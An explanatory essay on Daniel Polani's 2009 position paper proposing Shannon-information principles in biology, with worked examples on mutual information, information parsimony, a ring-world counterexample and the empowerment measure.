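# Daniel Polani's "Information: Currency of Life?" (2009)

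## What the essay proposes, and the idea of information it uses

*Information: Currency of Life?* is an essay in theoretical biology by Daniel Polani, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire who studies artificial intelligence and the role of the body and senses in cognition. It appeared in the HFSP Journal in October 2009 (volume 3, issue 5, pages 307–316). Polani asks whether biology has general principles that can be stated in terms of Shannon information, which measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The measure does not depend on meaning or value, so a weather report and a football score can carry the same number of bits.

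### Principles beside the genetic code and ATP

Biology has few universal laws, and Polani writes in the abstract that in biology "the exception is mostly the rule". He names the genetic code and ATP as two things that hold nearly everywhere. The genetic code is the table by which cells translate triplets of DNA letters into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. ATP is the small molecule that cells break down to power their chemical work. Polani thinks recent results indicate that "a large class of principles based on Shannon's concept of information" may complement these two.

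Polani puts this cautiously. His title is a question, and he calls the piece a position paper, meaning it argues for a line of research rather than reporting an experiment. He offers to discuss "promising pathways" toward formulating the principles, not a finished set of laws.

An informational principle would also be universal in a different way from the genetic code or ATP. Those are particular pieces of chemistry, and their spread is usually explained by inheritance from common ancestors. A principle about information would not depend on any particular molecule. It would apply to a bacterium and a bird because both have to act on incomplete knowledge of their surroundings, and it should apply equally to an organism with unfamiliar chemistry.

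Some of the motive for wanting such principles comes from guided self-organisation, a field covered in the same issue of the journal. Mikhail Prokopenko, then at the Australian research agency CSIRO, wrote the issue's editorial on the subject. He defines self-organisation as the evolution of a system into an organised form without external pressures. *Recent Advances in Guided Self-Organization* (2022), a call for papers from the journal *Entropy*, repeats the definition and illustrates it with a heated fluid that settles into regular convection cells and a swarm that changes shape as a predator approaches.

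"Guided" self-organisation sounds like a contradiction, since the definition rules out external pressure. Ay, Der and Prokopenko (2011), in *Guided self-organization*, resolve it with an example about ants. Ants that lay and follow scent can form efficient paths between nest and food although no ant knows the whole network. Now suppose someone adds another source of the scent upwind. In an experiment from 1982 that Ay and colleagues cite, Argentine ants travelled significantly farther toward a scent source in wind than in still air. The experimenters had changed the ants' environment and left their nervous systems alone. Guidance of this kind, they argue, is compatible with self-organisation, because nobody has altered how the individual ants make decisions. (That further scent sources could steer a whole trail network is something they imagine, not something the experiment showed.)

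They then propose that guided self-organisation combines objectives that do not depend on the task with constraints that do. A task-independent objective requires a quantity that one can compute without first saying what the system is for, and Shannon's information quantities have that property. One study that Ay and colleagues introduce, for instance, gives a robot no destination and derives the learning rules for its controller from a single aim, to maximise the information that the robot's past sensor readings carry about its future ones.

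### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, set out the theory in 1948. According to Bartal and Jagodnik (2022), in *Progress in and Opportunities for Applying Information Theory to Computational Biology*, his work covered both the compression of data and the limits on communication over noisy channels. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable $X$ that takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$:

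$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A DNA letter that is equally likely to be A, C, G or T has 2 bits. Real sequences are less even. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, gives an example from the bacterium *E. coli*. Among 33 known sequences of its genes for transfer RNA, which helps to assemble proteins, 17 have a C at position 28, and the other 16 are split among A, G and T. The entropy at that position is about 1.765 bits. A guess of C would be right about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if all four letters were equally likely.

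Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable gives about another. It is the uncertainty about $X$ beforehand, less the average uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Suppose an animal stands at a fork. Food lies to the left or to the right with equal chance, and a smell points to the correct side 90% of the time, whichever side that is. Before sniffing, the animal faces 1 bit of uncertainty. After sniffing, it faces a 90:10 bet, and the entropy of that bet is

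$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

So the smell, which is right 90% of the time, carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the location of the food, not 0.9 bits. A cue that was right half the time would carry no information, and the number of bits rises slowly at first as reliability increases above one half.

The same arithmetic applies to the letters in a molecule. In Adami's example, knowing the letter at position 28 gives on average about 0.64 bits of information about the letter at position 41. It completely determines the letter at position 42, because the letters at 28 and 42 pair when the molecule folds, and a mutation that breaks the pairing produces a molecule that works badly. Selection has left a statistical trace that can be measured in bits, even though no animal or sense organ is involved.

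Mutual information depends on the circumstances as well as on the cue. If the food lay on the left 90% of the time, the animal would be fairly sure of the answer already, and the very same smell would carry only about 0.211 bits. Channel capacity removes this dependence. A channel is anything that turns an input $X$ into an output $Y$ with fixed probabilities, and its capacity is the largest mutual information it can carry, over all ways of choosing the inputs:

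$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The smell provides the most information when the odds are even, and its capacity is that maximum, 0.531 bits per sniff. Shannon proved that, with a suitable code, a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired, but cannot do so at any rate above it.

### The perception-action loop

An organism receives signals and acts, and its actions change the signals it receives next. This cycle is called the perception-action loop. Ay and colleagues describe a growing body of work on how information flows around it.

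One turn of the loop goes as follows for the animal at the fork. The world is in some state $W$, with the food on the left, say. That state affects the animal's sensors, which take a value $S$. The sensor value alters something inside the animal, $M$, where traces of earlier sniffs may also remain. The animal then performs an action $A$ and turns left. The action changes the world, or at least the animal's place in it, to a new state $W'$, and the next sensor value $S'$ therefore depends partly on what the animal did:

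$$W \to S \to M \to A \to W' \to S'$$

With the loop written this way, Shannon's theory can be applied to every arrow. One especially useful result is the data-processing inequality, by which an action that depends on the world only through the senses cannot carry more information about the world than the senses took in. Suppose the animal's nerves garble the smell in one case out of ten. It will then turn the right way 82% of the time, and its turns will carry 0.320 bits about the food, down from the 0.531 that reached the nose. Further processing in the brain could not recover the lost information.

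A second sniff could give the animal more information. If the errors in the two sniffs are independent, the sniffs together provide about 0.742 bits. An animal can therefore act to sense better, which is why researchers treat sensing and acting as one loop rather than two separate problems.

The loop also contains a channel from the action $A$ through the world to the later sensor value $S'$. The capacity of this channel, which Polani and two colleagues named empowerment, measures how much an agent can affect its own future.

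In a keynote abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Polani describes any decision by an organism as the acquisition, selection and processing of information, and finally its "concentration and enaction". He grants that this loop was already well established, but claims that information theory greatly increases its predictive power, enough to conjecture which behaviours and brain structures informational pressures alone would favour. He does not test this claim in the abstract, where a test would be out of place.

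### What "currency" could mean

"Currency" in Polani's title could mean something organisms spend, something worth acquiring, or a common unit for comparing unlike activities. Information could easily fit one of these meanings without fitting the others.

Biologists often call ATP the cell's energy currency, and cells do make ATP and use it up. Information is not used up in this way. An animal that has used a smell to find food has spent energy and time, but it still knows where the food is. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), by Alexander Klyubin, Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, points to mounting evidence that organisms invest considerable metabolic energy in acquiring and processing information. On that description, energy is the currency, and organisms spend it to get information. Information still matters to an organism's energy budget, since handling more of it may take more energy, and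 an argument about natural selection can start from there.

The claim that information is worth acquiring is much closer to what Polani has written elsewhere. In the 2020 keynote abstract, he calls information a central resource, "akin in importance to energy", that organisms seek and use. In the notes to *Daniel Polani on information theory and embodied cognition*, the podcast host Verschure similarly summarises Polani's view as being that organisms gain access to new ecological niches when they capture more relevant information.

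Biologists already use bits as a common unit. *Information processing in living systems* (Tkačik and Bialek, 2014) reviews informational analyses of subjects as different as the diversity of sequences in protein families and the velocities of birds in a flock. Adami compares one 57-unit stretch of protein, the homeodomain, in rodents and in primates. The two groups differ in which positions hold the information, but the totals are about 109 and 110 bits, equal within statistical error. Without a common unit, one could list the differences between the two versions but could not find that the totals match. This is an easy case because it compares the same protein in two groups of mammals. It would be much harder to learn something from comparing a protein with a flock.

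The 2009 abstract best supports reading "currency" as a common unit. Polani refers to "generic informational principles", and principles that hold across very different organisms need a quantity that can be measured in all of them. The comparison with ATP brings to mind something organisms spend, but the abstract doesn't describe them as spending information, and it gives no rate of exchange between bits and energy or between bits and survival. *From chemical metabolism to life*, an article on the origin of the genetic code, goes further than the abstract. It adds information to matter, energy, space and time as a fifth "authentic physical currency", using "currency" to mean a basic constituent of the world.

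Polani stresses that information, unlike energy, is not additive. This makes the bit different from money even as a unit, because one can measure unlike things in bits but cannot in general add the measurements as one adds coins. Each of the two sniffs at the fork carries 0.531 bits, but together they carry 0.742 rather than 1.062, because the second sniff partly repeats what the first provided. Two cues can also carry more information together than the sum of what each carries alone. If food lies on the left exactly when two cues match, each cue alone may carry no information about where the food is, while both together show where it is.

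Shannon's measure leaves out meaning, which makes it an odd choice for the study of life. William Bialek, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and Naftali Tishby, who use information theory to study the nervous system, concede in *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007) that Shannon's theory "has no place for the value or meaning of the information". The omission also makes the measure widely applicable. Calculating the 0.531 bits requires only the probabilities, so the figure would be the same if the smell came from a predator, or if the animal were a moth with antennae or a bacterium with chemical receptors.

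The amount of information an organism gets can also limit how well it performs, regardless of what the information is about. By an inequality due to the information theorist Robert Fano, any organism that gets no more than 0.531 bits about a left-or-right question whose two answers are equally likely will answer wrongly at least 10% of the time, whatever organ it uses and whatever is at stake.

However, such limits apply to thermostats as well as moths. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a paper on information as a mark of living systems, notes that informational measures usefully describe many non-living things, and argues that organisms differ because they actively use information to stay alive. A biological principle based on Shannon's mathematics therefore has to connect the number of bits an organism handles with how well it does.

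## Why selection should punish wasted information

Polani argues that an organism with a suboptimal strategy for processing information "would waste metabolic energy", and that evolution would select against it. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas (2010) quote this argument in *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model* before they attack it.

The argument depends on three premises: processing information uses metabolic energy, a suboptimal strategy wastes some of that energy, and the waste affects survival enough, relative to other factors, for evolution to select against it. If all three hold, one should expect information parsimony, meaning that organisms process no more information than their level of success requires. Polani (2011) states this principle explicitly in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*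 and cites the 2009 essay for it.

### What a bit costs

Erasing one bit of memory dissipates at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This limit, known as Landauer's principle, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. It applies specifically to erasure, since Charles Bennett showed that one can in principle measure something and store the result without dissipating any energy, as *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) recounts. But an organism with a finite memory must eventually overwrite it and dissipate energy.

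This minimum energy is tiny, though. A 20-watt human brain working at the minimum could rewrite about 78 billion bits per second in each of its neurons, according to a calculation in *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026). If neurons worked near this limit, processing information would take almost no energy, and selection would have very little to act on.

Real neurons use far more energy per bit than the physical minimum. In 1998 Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson used work on blowflies to estimate how much. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) gives their figures as about 10⁴ ATP molecules per bit at a chemical synapse, where one neuron signals to another, and 10⁶ to 10⁷ for signals sent as spikes, the brief electrical pulses that travel along nerve fibres. An ATP molecule yields very roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, though the amount depends on conditions inside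 the cell (*Reduced Gibbs free energy supply hinders brain information processing during mental fatigue*, 2026). So a bit at a synapse takes around 10⁻¹⁵ joules, some 300,000 times the physical minimum, and a bit sent in spikes takes at least a hundred times as much as a bit at a synapse.

*Brain activity and cognition* attributes the gap partly to noise and high redundancy in neural networks. The estimates may also be somewhat off. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a recent review, reports that spikes use significantly less energy than the standard budgets assign them, while recycling transmitter at synapses may use more. Corrections of this size would be far too small to close the gap.

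So organisms do use energy to process information, but mostly because of how neurons are built. This is a difficulty for a principle meant to hold for any organism, whatever it is made of. The thermodynamic minimum applies to every organism but is negligible, while the energy use that selection could plausibly act on depends on the organism's machinery and would be different in a bacterium.

The best evidence on how energy use grows with information rate comes from the eyes of flies. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, put electrodes into the light-sensing cells of four species and showed them the same flickering light many times. They used the repeats to separate signal from noise, and Shannon's theory to convert the two into bits per second. They then estimated how much ATP each cell's ion pumps used from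 its voltage and electrical resistance. In light close to full daylight, the cells of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* carried about 200 bits per second and those of a large flesh fly about 1,130. The figures work out at roughly 3 million ATP molecules per bit in the fruit fly and 10 million in the flesh fly, so the faster cells also used more energy per bit.

Within a single cell, by contrast, the energy used per bit falls as the light gets brighter, because the cell has more to transmit but uses about 20% of its maximum consumption even in the dark, just to stay ready to signal. A fly that used its eyes less would therefore save energy, but its energy use would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of bits it transmitted. Having worse eyes would save energy even in the dark, where a fruit fly's cell uses about a twentieth as much ATP as a flesh fly's. Niven and colleagues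 conclude that these energy demands severely penalise excess capacity. This supports Polani's argument, except that energy use depends at least as much on how much information a cell *can* carry as on how much it does carry. Brains also use a lot of energy even when they aren't signalling. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) cites measurements in which at least 40% of the brain's ATP consumption under mild anaesthesia is a baseline that continues without any spiking.

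There is also more direct evidence that neurons carry less information than they could. Harris and colleagues artificially changed the conductance (how strongly an incoming spike drives current into the next cell) of synapses on the path from the eye to the visual cortex. Raising the conductance kept increasing the bits per second, but the bits per joule peaked at the natural value. Efficiency fell to 62% of the peak at half the natural conductance, 73% at three times, and 35% at twelve times. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* similarly describes how most synapses release transmitter with a fairly low probability, although a higher one would transmit more information.

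Stone (2026), in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, accounts for about 77% of the variation in the Harris measurements with a model that combines Shannon's formula with a limit on how much noise a synapse can remove for a given amount of energy. The model takes the location of peak efficiency from the experiment, so it explains how quickly efficiency falls on either side of the peak but not why the peak occurs there. Stone thinks evolution's "default currency" for assessing fitness probably depends on bits per joule rather than bits per second, though he allows that some sensory and motor neurons need to maximise their information rate even at poor efficiency.

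### How many bits a task needs

A synapse with excellent bits per joule still wastes energy if the animal has no use for the bits. To say which bits are wasted, one needs to know how many the animal needs, and Polani's 2011 paper gives a way to calculate this. Let $S$ be the state of the world and $A$ the action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking each action in each state. The relevant information for a level of success $u$ is then

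$$I_{\text{rel}}(u)=\min_{\pi\,:\,E[U]\,\ge\,u} I(S;A)$$

The least information an agent needs to reach an expected utility (average payoff) of $u$ is the lowest mutual information between state and action among all policies that reach $u$. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the agent's actions depend on the state of the world.

Suppose an animal is at a fork where the food is on the left or the right and the ground is wet or dry, with all four combinations equally likely. It can turn left or right, and only the food matters. A sensor that reports both features delivers 2 bits, but the animal needs only 1 bit, the side the food is on, to turn the correct way every time. If being right 90% of the time is enough, the policy that needs the least information is to turn toward the food with probability 0.9, whether the ground is wet or dry. This requires 0.531 bits, the same number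 as for the 90% reliable smell.

Lower levels of success require much less information. Being right 75% of the time takes 0.189 bits, and 60% takes only 0.029. Going from 90% to 100% takes another 0.469 bits, nearly as much as going from a coin toss to 90%. The information needed per unit of improvement grows without bound as the animal approaches perfection, so if each bit carries any penalty at all, the best policy in this example includes some mistakes. Thermodynamics gives some independent support for tolerating errors. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Does nature favor cool computations?* (2016), the physicist David Wolpert argues that precise computation requires energy while noisy computation may need less.

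However, $I(S;A)$ counts only the information that affects the action. An animal that senses the wet ground and ignores it scores 1 bit, the same as an animal that never sensed it, even though the first may be spending energy on twice as much sensing. Relevant information is thus a lower limit on what the animal has to take in, and it could be far less than what the animal spends energy to sense. The surplus isn't necessarily waste, since the same animal might need to know about the wet ground an hour later for another task.

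Polani applies the definition to a simulated agent that walks around an 11-by-11 grid, one square at a time, looking for a goal. The results depend heavily on the layout:

| Task | Average steps, best policy | Bits per step needed | Average steps with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in a corner | 10.1 | 0.166 | 14.5 |
| Goal in the centre | 5.5 | 1.17 | about 205 |
| Goal in a corner, directions scrambled | 10.1 | more than 1.1 | more than 222 |

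With the goal in the north-east corner, an agent that knows nothing can get there by stepping north or east at random, because the walls stop it from overshooting. The walls don't help if the goal is in the centre, so the same agent can only walk at random. For the last row, Polani kept the corner goal but shuffled the agent's four actions separately in each square, so that the action that leads north in one square might lead west in the next. The best routes are the same length as before, but the agent needs more than six times as much information per step to follow them.

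Polani is interested here in how a well-suited body can reduce the brain's work. The scrambled grid also shows a problem with testing parsimony on animals because, as he notes, someone watching the agent from outside would see no difference in its strategy. One can't infer from an animal's movements alone how much information it uses or whether it uses too much.

### From saved bits to saved energy

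Whether a strategy is wasteful also depends on what a bit costs relative to what it gains. Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, make this explicit. They give an agent a total cost

$$F=\frac{1}{\beta}I+C$$

where $I$ is the information that passes from its observations to its actions, $C$ is the cost of doing the task badly, and $\beta$ sets the conversion rate between the two. When $\beta$ is large, bits are cheap and the agent should use a lot of them. When it is small, the agent should put up with worse performance. Fox and Tishby think evolved agents are unlikely to be more complex than they need to be to perform well, but they offer this as a motivation for the mathematics and do not measure $\beta$ in any organism. Without a value for $\beta$, one can find the cheapest way to reach a given level of success but cannot say which level selection should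 favour.

Using less information can also increase energy use elsewhere. In *Nonequilibrium energetics of sensing and actuation by a smart active particle*, Cocconi, Mahault and Piro (2026) model a microscopic swimmer that senses which way to go and steers accordingly, and they calculate separately the energy it dissipates in swimming, steering and sensing. A more precise sensor dissipates more energy, but a noisy one makes the swimmer keep correcting its heading to follow a fluctuating reading, which also takes energy. The design that uses the least energy for sensing therefore may not use the least overall.

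Evolution has not pushed related species to the same efficiency. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* reports that a motion-sensitive neuron called H1 encodes 20% more information about a moving scene in blowflies than in flesh flies, but fires at a rate about 45% higher, so each spike carries less information. Perhaps this is waste that selection has failed to remove, or perhaps the extra information is worth the energy to a blowfly. The recordings can't show which is true, because nobody knows how the extra information affects the fly's survival. This seems like the weakest point in the selection argument, because a defender can explain almost any apparent waste by supposing that the information was useful.

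### The ring-world counterexample

Agarwala and colleagues object to the more basic idea that good behaviour has to be good information processing. For the sake of argument, they formulate a "strong hypothesis": "Behaviors that are optimal for an organism's survival are necessarily information optimal." They then build a simple world in which it is false.

The world is a ring of discrete sites with one food source. At each time step the source moves one site clockwise with probability $x$, one site anticlockwise with probability $x$, and otherwise stays put. Here $x$ is the source's mobility, and the values studied are between 1/4 and 1/3. Food is most plentiful at the source and decreases with distance. A creature can jump to any site, and when it lands it learns its exact distance from the source, but not the direction.

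Suppose the creature knows where the source is now. The source is most likely to be found in the same place next, but if the creature goes there and the source moves, the creature will be one step away without knowing on which side the source is. If the creature instead aims one site to the left, it gives up the most likely spot but stays fully informed, because the source will be zero, one or two steps away and each distance corresponds to exactly one position.

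Agarwala and colleagues compare three strategies. The information-maximising creature always makes the move that leaves it least uncertain. The maximum-likelihood creature always goes to the source's most probable next position. A hybrid creature goes for the most probable position when it knows where the source is, and otherwise moves so as to find out. Their formulas give the following percentages of time in the long run:

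| Strategy | Knows the source's position ($x=0.30$) | On the source ($x=1/4$) | On the source ($x=0.30$) | On the source ($x=1/3$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-maximising | 100% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Hybrid | 62.5% | 37.5% | 30.6% | 26.7% |
| Maximum-likelihood | 39.5% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 30.8% |

The information-maximising creature knows the most at every mobility and the maximum-likelihood creature the least, but the ranking by food changes with mobility. If a creature eats only when it lands on the source, as a predator must catch its prey, the hybrid does best up to a mobility of about 0.275, maximum likelihood from there to about 0.317, and information maximisation only above that. The best strategy changes in the same order with several other ways of spreading the food around the source, but with one other, the information-maximising creature loses to maximum likelihood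 even at $x=1/3$.

Even where the information-maximising creature wins, it feeds by chance rather than by using what it knows. It always aims one site to the side of the source, so it lands on the source only when the source happens to step that way, which it does with probability $x$. This happens more often when the source moves more.

This works as a refutation of the strong hypothesis. The information-maximising creature always picks the move with the most food among those that keep it fully informed, so no other fully informed creature could eat more in the long run. Creatures that accept some uncertainty do eat more over most of the range, so the best feeding strategy there, whatever it is, can't be information optimal.

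But the strong hypothesis is the critics' own wording, and it is about information maximisation, the idea that organisms gather as much information as they can. The argument they quote from Polani is about wasting energy, and they describe his proposal as *parsimonious* information processing. In the ring world, information takes no energy, so none can be wasted on it. If anything, the finding that a creature which knows the source's position 40% of the time can eat more than one that always knows it fits parsimony. It doesn't confirm parsimony, though, because Agarwala and colleagues measured what each creature knows and did not look for the least information with which it could have gathered the same food.

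The information-maximising creature in their model knows the rules of its world, measures distance perfectly and can jump any distance without penalty. They think that if it can't win with these advantages, it should do no better under realistic conditions. Penalising movement would help the maximum-likelihood creature most, since it travels the least. Penalising memory would make no difference, they say, because all three creatures keep the same running record of where the source might be. That is true of the creatures as designed, but giving them all the same record leaves open whether a creature could feed itself just as well with a cruder one, which is the question parsimony raises.

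Polani does not cite the counterexample in his 2011 paper, and the ring world does not refute his statement of the principle there, which is to minimise the information needed for "a sufficient utility". But he is partly responsible for the confusion, because a few paragraphs earlier he offers evidence for "information-maximization principles in biology", and for sensors that work at physical limits, as reasons to take informational optimality seriously in general. The maximisation and parsimony hypotheses can agree when an animal needs every bit it can get, as it might when hunting in near darkness. They disagree about available information that wouldn't improve the animal's success, which only a maximiser should take.

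Agarwala and colleagues come close to this distinction when they suggest extensions of their model. They imagine a creature that needs two nutrients and can make only a limited number of receptors to detect them. If it is about to die for lack of one, they write, it might give up information about the other to better sense the one it lacks, even though it would then know less in total.

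## Empowerment: the capacity to affect one's own future

Empowerment concerns the information that flows from an organism's actions to what it later senses, whereas parsimony concerns the information that flows from the world into those actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) to assess how good a situation is without designing a new criterion for every task.

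Their inspiration came partly from games. Othello players do well by preferring positions with high mobility, meaning many legal moves. In *Keep Your Options Open*, the same three researchers interpret several things that benefit organisms as giving them more options. A bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer, so it can reach more places, and a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates. Empowerment generalises mobility, but it includes only options whose results the agent can perceive.

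Empowerment suits the search for general principles in *Information: Currency of Life?* because one definition covers any organism that can sense and act. The paper's abstract does not mention the measure.

### Counting distinguishable futures

Let $w$ be the present state of the world, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ the agent's next $n$ actions, and $S'$ what its sensors read after the last of them. The agent's $n$-step empowerment is

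$$\mathfrak{E}_n(w)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S'\mid w)$$

Empowerment is a channel capacity in which each input is a whole sequence of actions. It is as if the agent were using the world to send a message to its later self, and empowerment were the most information it could get through. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the sequences, so it doesn't depend on how the agent usually acts. In this basic version, the agent commits to a sequence in advance and doesn't react to what happens along the way.

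When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart, as Csaky (2026) proves in *Prediction and Empowerment*. For example, suppose an agent on a large square grid sees its own position and can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. Away from the walls, it can be in any of 5 cells after one step. In a corner, walls block two of the moves and leave it in place, so it can be in only 3.

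| Steps | Action sequences | Cells reachable in the open | Cells reachable from a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 (2.32 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) |
| 2 | 25 | 13 (3.70 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 (5.93 bits) | 21 (4.39 bits) |

Action sequences far outnumber reachable cells because many sequences end in the same cell. Going north and then east has the same result as going east and then north, so having both gives no more empowerment than having one.

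Noise lowers the figure. Suppose the open ground is icy, and the agent carries out its chosen action 80% of the time but otherwise does one of the other four at random. It can still reach all 5 cells, but its one-step empowerment falls to

$$\log_2 5-\left(0.8\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.8}+0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.05}\right)\approx 2.32-1.12=1.20\text{ bits}$$

The amount subtracted is the uncertainty that remains about where the agent will end up after it has chosen an action. An icy cell in the open therefore gives less empowerment than a dry corner. If the agent were equally likely to end up in any of the 5 cells whatever it did, its empowerment would be zero.

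Empowerment depends on what an agent can sense as well as how it can move. An agent that can sense its column but not its row has only 1.58 bits of empowerment on dry open ground, because its five possible positions fall in only three columns. If it could also sense its row, its empowerment would rise to 2.32 bits with the same set of moves.

### Balancing, sensing and a robot dog

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and his co-authors applied the measure to a standard problem in control engineering. A metre-long pole was hinged to a cart, and a controller could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The controller had no instruction to keep the pole upright, which is the usual goal. For each state of the pole, the researchers calculated how much a sequence of ten pushes could affect the pole's final angle, and the controller always made the push that led to the state with more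 empowerment.

The controller that maximized empowerment balanced the pole on the cart. Once the pole leans past a critical angle, it falls whatever the controller does, and empowerment drops to zero. Near the vertical, the controller's pushes still affect what happens to the pole. Empowerment is about 0.07 bits higher when the pole leans to one side while swinging back up than when it is upright, but the controller can't reach such states and stay in them. The balancing therefore results from both the pursuit of empowerment and the physics of the cart.

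In a second experiment, researchers evolved a sense organ for a simulated agent. The agent lives on a grid with a source whose signal weakens with distance. Its sensor has up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around the agent and reports only which one receives the strongest signal. The layout of the detectors evolved over 1,000 generations, with four-step empowerment as fitness, less a small penalty for each detector. For agents up to 11 cells from the source, the best layouts were compact blobs, which roughly show where the agent is relative to the source. From 12 cells outward, they were thin arcs, which show only the direction of the source.

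No one had programmed this switch, and it suggests how a single principle could produce different sense organs in different niches. However, because the researchers chose empowerment as the fitness function, the experiment shows where selection for empowerment would lead but not whether natural selection favours it.

When they instead kept the sensor fixed and evolved the agent's movements, many quite different sets of movements did equally well. They predict that selection for empowerment would constrain organs of movement less than sense organs, at least where movement takes little energy. They expect real animals to face additional selection on movement, because muscles use a lot of energy and have mechanical limits, and this would make the prediction hard to check.

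The third experiment used a real robot, Sony's AIBO dog. It lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, while an infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. At intervals, the researchers put a book in front of the robot for 100 actions. They then searched for a two-state memory, updated from the robot's own actions and readings, that would raise its empowerment the most. The memory they found closely tracked whether the book was present, although the search used no direct information about the book. The robot's movements affected its sensor readings differently when the book was there, so remembering whether it was there increased the robot's empowerment.

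### Why evolution might favour it

An animal finds out only rarely and late whether a habit helps it survive, and sometimes it finds out by dying. Populations are also small compared with the number of behaviours they might try. *Keep Your Options Open* argues that organisms would therefore benefit from a guide that is local (they can assess it over the near future) and universal (it works in many niches). Control over the near future could be such a guide, because an animal often loses control before it dies. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani, treats zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, so an agent that seeks empowerment also avoids dying.

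Salge and his co-authors distinguish a strong hypothesis, that organisms compute empowerment, from a weak one, that they behave as if they did. The strong hypothesis looks implausible. In the 2008 study, finding the empowerment of a single state of the pole took a model of the physics and 640,000 short simulations (1,024 sequences of pushes from each of 625 slightly different starting points). Klyubin and his co-authors themselves think organisms are unlikely to measure empowerment directly. They suggest that evolution might instead condense it into drives such as hunger, pain avoidance and temperature regulation.

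This suggestion weakens the argument from late feedback. Natural selection acts only through survival and reproduction, so a drive toward control can spread only if ancestors who had it left more descendants. The drive itself would still have had to evolve through late feedback. The benefit would come afterwards, when a general preference for keeping control guides an animal in situations that its more specific drives don't cover.

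There is little evidence from real organisms. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people performing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and did better when they had more empowerment. The frustration fits the weak hypothesis, but the better performance would be expected anyway, since a task is easier when one's actions have more effect.

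### Options without a ranking

Empowerment treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. An animal that could set ten lights on or off in any combination would have 10 bits of empowerment, whereas a fork where one path leads to food and the other does not would give it only 1 bit. Csaky proves that, for any number of bits, one can construct a world in which an agent that maximises empowerment spends its time controlling a distraction of that size and learns nothing about what matters.

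Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv do not claim that every goal coincides with high empowerment. One might want the pole to fall to the right, for instance. But they argue that someone with an upright pole can easily make it fall to the right, while someone with a fallen pole can't raise it. High empowerment is therefore a good position to be in before one knows the goal. The title of their other 2005 paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, includes the necessary qualification.

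Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, have proved a version of this claim and shown when it fails. They consider an agent that learns only later which states will bring rewards. If the world has a finite number of states and the rewards are equally uncertain everywhere, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum average payoff. But if rewards vary more in some states than in others, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and gain almost nothing from it. The guarantee also fails when rewards vary smoothly across a continuous world, where an agent may be able to reach very many distinguishable states that are all worth about the same.

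This is a serious problem for a biological principle, because the few states that contain food, mates or predators matter far more to an animal than the rest.

One possible reply is to measure empowerment over a longer horizon. Hunting takes time and energy, which lowers a predator's short-term empowerment, but a meal extends its life and so increases the range of things it can do later. Klyubin and his co-authors argue that with a long enough horizon, empowerment covers the pursuit of particular targets such as prey. The ten lights would also lose their appeal if the horizon were long enough to include starvation.

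However, the horizon is a free choice, and it affects which states have the highest empowerment. Ji and colleagues simulated two rooms joined by a door and found that with a short horizon, empowerment was high at the door and in the middle of each room, but with a longer one it was concentrated at the door. If a defender of the hypothesis can choose the horizon after seeing how an animal behaves, the hypothesis will fit almost any behaviour.

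Long horizons are also hard to compute. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, put three kinds of agent on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, food restored 15, and an agent with no energy could no longer move. Food came and went at the sources, and an agent could tell whether a source had any only by standing on it.

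The empowerment agent, which looked five steps ahead, went to one of two food sources and stayed nearby. So did an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek both preferred states and informative observations. A third agent followed the maximum occupancy principle, which favours the most varied future paths of actions and states. This agent kept travelling between the two sources, about 13 times per thousand steps, compared with about 4 for the active inference agent.

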